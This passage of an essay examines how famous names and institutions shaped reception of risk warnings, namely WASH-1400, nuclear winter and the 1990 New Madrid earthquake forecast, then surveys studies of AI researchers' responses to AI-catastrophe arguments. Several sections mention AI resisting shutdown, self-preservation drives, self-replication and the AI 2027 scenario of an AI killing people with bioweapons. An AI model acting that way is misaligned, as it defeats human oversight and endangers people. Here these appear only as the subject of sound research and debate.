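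WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over regulation, said in a press release that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Its chairman praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". The government used the study as definitive proof that reactors were safe, according to a summary of *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

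After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its executive summary, the regulator appointed seven reviewers, including earlier critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the basic method and called the study a substantial advance. But they found that it had too little data, handled common cause failures poorly and used the wrong statistics in places. They were not convinced by its claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

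Lewis's group concluded that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its margin of error, but could not tell whether its risk estimates were too high or too low. Harold Lewis, who chaired the group, repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Some of the study's errors exaggerated the risk. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Operating experience could not settle the question, because large commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years. Three hundred reactor-years without a core melt made a rate above 1 in 100 per reactor-year unlikely, but were too few to show whether the rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000.

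Lewis and colleagues also criticised how the study had treated its critics. The regulator had announced that the team carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments, but the reviewers found that it had ignored or evaded some good ones. The main text was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it. Most policy makers and members of the public read only the executive summary, which did not adequately convey the uncertainty or how bad an accident could be.

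Hendrie, who now chaired the commission, sent Congress its response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It kept the method and wanted its staff to use it more widely where the data were good enough.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, operating upsets and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, therefore credits the study with identifying in advance the weaknesses behind the accident.

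The accident fits less well with the study's headline figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5%. At a rate of one per 1,000, it was about 26%, or roughly 17 times as high. One accident is not enough to establish the rate, however. The plant also released little radiation, which agrees with the study's view that most core melts would kill few people or none. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's results were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably too pessimistic.

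The regulator's endorsement of WASH-1400 misled readers mainly about how much was known. As in the dispute over particle colliders, the chance that the argument was flawed was far larger than the tiny risk reported. The study's most useful findings were about which failures mattered most, but they got much less publicity than its comparison of reactor risks with other dangers.

### Nuclear winter, 1983

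In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight reaching the ground. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes how Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, realised that the loss of sunlight could cause severe cooling, and joined Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, to model the effect. Turco is credited with the term "nuclear winter", and the study became known as TTAPS, from the authors' initials.

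The share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke falls exponentially with its thickness:

share of sunlight = e^(−τ)

Here τ (tau) measures how much smoke lies overhead. When τ is 1, about 37% of the light gets through, and when τ is 3, only 5% does. If the estimated amount of smoke were wrong by a factor of three, the forecast could change from a dull day to near-darkness. The team had to estimate how many cities would burn, how much smoke each would produce, how high it would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. If each of those four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

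The first climate model was also very simple. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. In its main scenarios, inland temperatures fell as low as about −25 °C.

Sagan told the public about nuclear winter before the journal *Science* had published the study. He was the best-known scientist on American television, and he used that fame because he thought science alone would not make the danger real to people, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. In October 1983 he wrote about it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, and at Halloween he addressed scientists and reporters in Washington. For a time the subject made front pages around the world, according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* published the paper on 23 December.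 The team had already presented its results to about a hundred other scientists at a closed meeting in April.

Sagan had relevant expertise. His research on the atmosphere of Mars had led to the study, according to the note introducing his article in *Foreign Affairs*. The note also listed honours including a Pulitzer prize and a Peabody award, which are evidence that he could explain science but not that he was right about smoke.

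Sagan also called for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. In "Nuclear Winter", published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of over 100,000 people and argued that there were far more weapons than deterrence could need. That argument does not depend on the climate model, so a reader could accept it and still doubt nuclear winter. Sagan's fame helped to publicise both at once.

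The nuclear winter theory angered some scientists. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile account, quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who thought the subject had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. Their complaints show that a famous author can also make specialists more suspicious, though an account written to discredit the theory is weak evidence of how many scientists agreed with them.

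The first major revision came from climate modellers who had taken nuclear winter seriously. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, used a three-dimensional model in which winds carried warmth from the oceans over the land and rain removed some of the smoke. The cooling it produced was much milder and shorter, and they compared it to autumn instead of winter. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable, but that failed harvests could still kill enormous numbers of people far from the fighting.

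Sagan made a more limited forecast in January 1991, after Iraq had threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. He warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across southern Asia. The wells burned for months, but the smoke mostly stayed low and its effects were regional. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. Its failure showed how much depends on the height the smoke reaches. It did not refute nuclear winter, because burning cities could send smoke much higher than burning wells.

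Later models partly revived the theory. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia and found that average global temperatures fell by 7 to 8 °C. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* contrasts a single-digit fall like this with the 1983 figure of −25 °C, as if the predicted cooling had shrunk. The comparison is misleading because the newer figure is a global average that includes the oceans, while the older one was for inland temperatures. Robock's simulation also produced cooling of more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia.

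Critics now focus on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Researchers can narrow this disagreement by studying large fires, but only a nuclear war would test the whole forecast.

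### An earthquake forecast for December 1990

Iben Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. He forecast a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid area of Missouri on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. The area had suffered some of the largest earthquakes in American history in 1811 and 1812, so the idea was not absurd. The fullest account is *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, a report for the US Geological Survey by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993). Two of them had publicly opposed the forecast, but the report reprints press articles and Browning's own writings for readers to check.

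The Moon and Sun stretch the solid Earth slightly, and Browning thought an unusually strong pull could set off an earthquake on a fault already under strain. The tidal pull he expected in December 1990 was less than 1% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had struck on either date. The extra stress on the rock was smaller than the stress that ordinary changes in air pressure often produce.

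Many readers had heard that Browning had been right before. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* traces the coverage to November 1989, when a Memphis newspaper introduced him as a scientist who had correctly predicted that October's San Francisco earthquake. A recording of his talk showed that he had actually forecast several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more "around the world" at about that time. Roughly 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 occur each year, so if they happen at random, the chance of at least one somewhere in any five days is about 78%. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can have, but Browning's forecast was so broad that its success was almost no evidence of skill.

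One earthquake specialist, David Stewart, took Browning seriously. Stewart had a doctorate in geophysics and directed a university centre for earthquake studies in Missouri. In June 1990 he sent officials and seismologists a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record, and in July the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported his view under the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously". Stewart claimed only that Browning's method deserved serious consideration, not that the earthquake would happen. But his support allowed reporters to present the forecast as one side of a debate between scientists.

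Nearly all other seismologists rejected the forecast. Robert Herrmann of St. Louis University called it alarmist and irresponsible in January, but many of his colleagues kept quiet because they did not want to dignify it with a reply. The national panel that evaluates earthquake predictions at first declined to examine the forecast, considering it scientifically insignificant. After the Geological Survey requested a full evaluation in September, the panel wrote a point-by-point rejection in less than two weeks and released it on 18 October. Three days later, newspapers revealed that Stewart had also promoted a psychic's forecast of a huge earthquake in North Carolina in 1976, which did not occur.

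The rejection came too late to calm people. A small earthquake on 26 September had already made the forecast seem more credible, and schools kept announcing closures after the panel's report. In Missouri alone, homeowners spent almost $22 million on extra earthquake insurance, and up to 40,000 pupils missed school on 3 December. More than thirty television and radio trucks gathered in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

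Not everyone who prepared believed Browning. Many residents told reporters they were taking precautions just in case, and some schools closed because their funding depended on attendance and they expected most pupils to stay at home. Emergency agencies sent out hundreds of thousands of leaflets on earthquake safety, usually without mentioning that scientists had rejected the forecast, which lent the forecast the agencies' authority. Memphis State University included a rebuttal with its leaflets. Spence and colleagues, one of whom directed the university's earthquake centre, thought people there were calmer, but they admit this was a subjective impression.

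No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. A forecast with a 50% chance can fail without being wrong, but Browning had also given chances of around 50% for earthquakes in Tokyo and California, and Stewart's memo put the chance of at least one of the three at 87%. Someone who had given the tidal method an even chance of being right should have lowered that to about 12%:

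(0.5 × 0.13) ÷ (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.12

This treats the chance of all three failing to occur as 13% if the method worked and nearly 100% if it didn't. A reader who began with the ordinary frequency of earthquakes would have given the forecast much less credence. The panel put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake near New Madrid in any two days at about 1 in 60,000, so raising it to 50% would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 60,000. Browning's forecast covered slightly smaller earthquakes and a few more days, which lowers the required ratio but still leaves it very large.

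Geologists and emergency planners used the scare to explain the real danger to people who had previously ignored it, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. That danger is hard to estimate. Seismologists at the time gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the area within 15 to 30 years, and none had occurred by the time of local radio station KBIA's retrospective, *30 Years Later* (2020). This counts only weakly against their estimate, since such a forecast should fail half the time. Unlike Browning, they had also given reasons that other specialists could examine.

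### What the names changed

| Case | What the name or institution helped to gain | How specialists responded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium letter | A hearing with the president and a small committee | They experimented, and British scientists judged a bomb feasible | The US built the bomb, but Germany never came close |
| *The Limits to Growth* | A worldwide audience | Economists attacked the assumptions, and later researchers compared scenarios with data | The main forecast is still open |
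| WASH-1400 | Official reassurance for about three years | Reviewers kept the method but rejected its claimed precision | A reactor partly melted and released little radiation |
| Nuclear winter | Front-page coverage | Modellers found milder effects, then disagreed about soot | No nuclear war has tested it |
| New Madrid earthquake | Wide publicity and costly preparations | Nearly all rejected the forecast | No earthquake came |

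A name or an institution probably helped each forecast win attention, but it is harder to tell how much, because each also came at a favourable moment. Roosevelt received Einstein's letter just after war broke out, Sagan spoke when many people already feared a nuclear war, and Browning's forecast reached the newspapers within weeks of the San Francisco earthquake. Stewart, the least famous of the endorsers, may have made the most difference, since reporters had no other earthquake specialist who would support Browning.

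These cases offer little evidence that a name alone changed specialists' estimates. Climate modellers revised the nuclear winter forecasts when they had better models, and Forrester's MIT professorship did not soften Nordhaus's criticism. But the peer-review experiments found that names can influence experts who think they are judging only the content. A historian would have trouble detecting that influence in letters and reports, so these disputes do not show that specialists are unaffected by names.

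Officials were more easily influenced, partly because they had to act before specialists agreed. The nuclear regulator publicly defended WASH-1400 until a panel that included its critics had reviewed the calculations. Seismologists almost unanimously rejected the earthquake forecast, but Missouri's emergency planners still treated the question as open because preparing unnecessarily was less risky for them than being caught unprepared.

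Events settled only some of the disputes. An explosion proved that an atomic bomb could work, and Browning was discredited when the earthquake he had forecast for December did not occur. Three Mile Island was more ambiguous, because it supported WASH-1400's list of weak points but counted against its headline probability. *The Limits to Growth* and nuclear winter more closely resemble the argument over AI catastrophe, since the most decisive test of each would be the predicted disaster.

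These five cases cannot show how often technical warnings, or their famous backers, turn out to be right. Even if two warnings in a random sample of five were correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. These five were instead chosen from warnings that won attention, which leaves out sound warnings that officials ignored because no famous scientist had signed them, and bad warnings that everyone forgot.

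## How AI researchers respond to arguments about AI risk

Old letters and official reports rarely show why a specialist changed or kept her view, but living experts can be asked. A handful of studies have presented arguments about AI catastrophe to people who work on AI or know the subject well. The studies from 2022 and 2023 are dated, since most of their participants answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They remain useful because few later studies have presented researchers with an argument and recorded how they responded.

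### Interviews with 97 researchers, 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, choosing 92 of them from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked each about the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended (the alignment problem) and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

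The researchers disagreed about both arguments. Some expected engineers to solve alignment as part of their normal work, or testers to catch faults before release. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and society survives them. Those who accepted either argument were quite likely to expect AI to match human abilities eventually. Of all the interviewees, 22% thought it never would.

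Five or six months later, 51% told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but they are self-reported. A "lasting effect" could be a large change in someone's estimate of the danger, a habit of noticing the word "alignment" in paper titles, or even a firmer conviction that the worry is misplaced. Some people may also have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many researchers would have reported new beliefs after half a year of ordinary AI news.

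Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25% of all 97.

### Which readings researchers preferred, 2022

Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate introductory material on AI safety. Participants scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns combined the three scores to rank the items roughly.

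| Place | Author | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning researcher |
| 2–3 | Sam Bowman | Machine-learning researcher |
| 2–3 | Vael Gates | Organiser of the survey, not an AI researcher |
| 4–5 | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI |
| 4–5 | Stuart Russell | Author of a standard AI textbook |
| 6 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at a grant-making foundation |
| 7 | Joseph Carlsmith | Philosopher |

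Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see experimental evidence. They disliked speculation and a focus on existential risk. Material admired by people already worried about AI, such as Carlsmith's, did worst.

The ratings cannot separate these preferences because Steinhardt and Carlsmith have different professions, write in different styles and make different claims. Steinhardt's winning entry was a series of four blog posts arguing that AI systems acquire new kinds of behaviour as they grow. He discussed risk at length only in the last post, so a researcher could agree with nearly all of the series and have no view on extinction.

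The ranking counts against the simplest explanation based on credentials. Russell is among the most eminent people in the field, yet he ranked below Gates, whose talk surveyed researchers' opinions and dealt directly with existential risk. Participants knew that Gates was running the study, which might have made them kinder, though Gates doubted this because they had criticised the materials freely. With 28 raters, small differences in the ranking may also be due to chance.

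None of the three questions covered whether the reading had changed anyone's mind. One reader of the results suggested adding a question about this, which would have helped because people often enjoy essays they already agree with.

### The experiment with swapped names

Another reader suspected that status influenced many of the participants' comments, since a claim may seem deep coming from a respected colleague but speculative coming from a stranger. The reader proposed giving researchers the same texts under different names, so that some would think a famous machine-learning researcher had written Cotra's essay. Gates thought status probably mattered but did not expect to have the time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

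No later study seems to have run it on AI researchers, although the finance journal's experiment with Vernon Smith's name shows that the method works. A rule of thumb gives the number of people who must read each version for an experiment to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

readers per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a famous name adds half a point, detecting the difference would take about 144 readers per version. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the finance experiment, where the rejection rate went from 23% to 65%, would take only about 22 per version. A pilot with fifty researchers could therefore show whether names matter as much for risk arguments as they did for that manuscript, though a null result would not rule out a smaller effect.

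Participants would have to be given texts they did not recognise, which seems achievable, at least with a general audience. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes giving the blog's readers anonymous essays on AI risk. Two-thirds had no idea who the author was, and only about 10% were fairly sure. Machine-learning researchers might know one another's prose better than these readers did. Because all the essays were anonymous, the experiment could not measure the effect of naming the author.

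### A tournament with prizes for persuasion, 2022

Ratings and interviews do not show whether arguments change probability estimates. The forecasting tournament of specialists and superforecasters measured those estimates directly. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

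According to Hadshar, participants worked in teams to revise their forecasts and written reasons over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts for that year, so they also rewarded the participants who most accurately predicted one another's answers.

AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. In team discussions, sceptics argued that it would be extremely hard to kill people in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to try. Others replied that an AI might have many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once.

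Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high. (The follow-up used a slightly different definition of extinction.)

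The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, organised a tournament in which participants could earn money by persuading others, but its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, because they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

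The evidence of bias is mixed. Someone who honestly thinks the danger is decades away should make extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Misjudging what others think is a better sign of bias. But participants could have kept their views without being biased, because many had probably heard the main arguments before, and an argument someone has already taken into account should not change their mind again.

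The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments under the announcement, one participant said they spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waited more than a week for replies. Another wanted live calls to discuss disagreements. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to one commenter, half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the debate lost many people whose knowledge might have been persuasive.

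One participant remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. If that was typical, people had little chance to be swayed by their teammates' reputations. Superforecasters and experts also had no good reason to defer to each other's records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the two groups later proved about equally accurate on short-run questions.

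### Twenty-two people who disagreed, 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a more cooperative task, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven people sceptical of AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts in relevant fields who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

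The participants had to find out why they disagreed. They looked especially for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and preferred ones that events would settle by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
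|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

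The two groups moved slightly closer together, though not always because of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policy makers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 had not. His point is fair but limited, since nobody has tried 1,000 hours.

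Bayes' rule shows how people can agree about an argument and remain far apart on the risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, and a concerned person at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If both give a new argument a likelihood ratio of 5, the sceptic moves to about 0.5% and the concerned person to about 63%, so the gap between them more than doubles in percentage points. For the sceptic to reach 25% by argument alone, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 333.

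Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group came from their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. It was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

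The best crux that events could settle by 2030 was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without it. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would on average close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from the two groups.

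Both groups also named as a crux whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, and they expected to learn a lot from the answer. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that people who see trusted colleagues change their minds infer that those colleagues have learned something important. Deference to the group could produce the same response, and the project's results cannot distinguish the two explanations. In either case, participants who had hardly changed their views after weeks of argument expected a source cue to move them if it came from people they already trusted. Nobody has yet tested the participants' prediction about their own behavior.

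Together, the two projects suggest that more discussion does little to bring informed people's estimates closer when they disagree about a distant, unprecedented event. They do not show that argument is useless in general, because the tournament covered several risks at once and the collaboration involved only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed so strongly.

People who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed more easily about what to do. The tournament's organisers asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, and both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. Persuading AI researchers or officials to act may therefore not require changing their risk estimates first.

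### Familiarity and concern, 2025

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field wrote nine statements based on common objections in the transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews, then invited 1,090 people to rate their agreement with each. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics. The table gives group averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

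| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
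| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Although 77% of respondents (78% in the paper's abstract) thought AI researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, 43% thought people overstated those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think her colleagues should take a danger seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it.

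Field found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and the risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that may resist control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others. But Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, at which one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in another, so many respondents must have held a mixture of views.

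The survey also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

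Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Learning about instrumental convergence could make a person doubt that an off switch is enough. But the survey measured familiarity and belief at the same time, so its results fit other explanations equally well. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and researchers who find the subject implausible are unlikely to learn its vocabulary.

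Safety researchers may account for part of the pattern, since they know the terms and chose the field because they were worried. At most about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% represents three or four people. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them trusted the off switch, about a quarter of the others did. That would be much closer to the 41%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most had at best only heard of safety researchers' term for it.

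Randomly assigning people to learn the arguments would distinguish between these explanations, and Field included a small test of this kind. Each participant read either Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about AI alignment, Bill Joy's warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic story about the near future, or, for comparison, an ordinary *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four short texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount.

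The text by a famous textbook author thus won more approval than the others, but it did not detectably change more minds. As in the earlier ratings, each author made a different argument, so his name may not have been the reason for the approval. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a test that small could miss a small or moderate effect. The test does suggest that reading a well-made argument for a few minutes rarely changes an expert's view much.

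About nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not take part, and we don't know how they would have answered. Some sceptics refuse such surveys on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined one of AI Impacts' surveys after reading the questions because he thought they took the doomsayers' perspective, Scientific American reported. Others may not respond because they find the subject boring, while those who already care about safety have a reason to reply.

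### An audience at Harvard, 2026

The latest study had a more receptive audience. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey by Kestin and Soares. They asked people before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely without interference. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people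 chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

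The people who knew least changed their views most. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, and both moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values. Two people are too few to support this explanation, because if each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time by chance.

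These ten also may not have been AI researchers. The question covered only how much they had heard or read about the arguments, and only eight of the 89 attendees were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. So the study is better evidence about familiarity with the debate than about professional expertise.

The attendees had all chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and they arrived far more worried than AI researchers in general. Soares had an interest in the result because he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the paper. The answers were anonymous, which limited the pressure to please him, but attendees may still have felt that they were expected to give a higher number after an hour of discussion. No comparison group heard a different speaker or read the same case without one.

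The pattern agrees with the tournament and the collaboration, in which people who had thought about AI risk for many hours barely changed their views. An argument is new evidence only to people who haven't already weighed it. But newcomers are also the most likely to rely on cues, such as an author on a Harvard stage, and the survey does not show how much of their rise came from the reasons they heard. It also measured their views only minutes after the event. Hovland and Weiss found that the advantage of a trusted source disappeared within four weeks, so surveying the same audience again after a month or two would show how much of the change lasted.

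## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

The Harvard attendees had to rate their own expertise, because no university or professional body certifies people in AI catastrophe. Any detailed account of such a catastrophe also raises questions from several fields. Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In that ending, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Checking this story would require at least six kinds of knowledge.

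| Question | Field |
|---|---|
| Would training give an AI goals that its developers did not intend? | Machine learning |
| Could it take over other computers before anyone stopped it? | Computer security |
| How soon could such a system exist? | Forecasting |
| Could it build factories and power plants that quickly? | Economics and engineering |
| Could a disease reach nearly everyone before anyone fell ill? | Biology |
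| Would governments give an AI that much power, or fail to take it back? | Politics |

No single credential covers all six, so each side can truthfully call the other unqualified. In a post relayed by Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that most AI insiders who expect a catastrophe know very little about the areas it would come from. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to insiders who are sure that no catastrophe will happen. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made a similar charge in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He thought the discussion ignored evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI", sociology and the history of technology. The fields he listed include his own but not virology or computer security.

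In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams says he thinks AI risk does not suit narrow specialists at all. He compares the present to the early Industrial Revolution, a great era for polymaths. He adds that the subject's breadth leaves enormous uncertainty at almost every level. Readers should therefore be about as wary of a polymath's confident forecast as of a specialist's.

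### Doing the work and discussing it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested whether he could pass for one. He and a physicist answered the same written questions. Of nine researchers who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were the physicist's and two thought Collins was the physicist.

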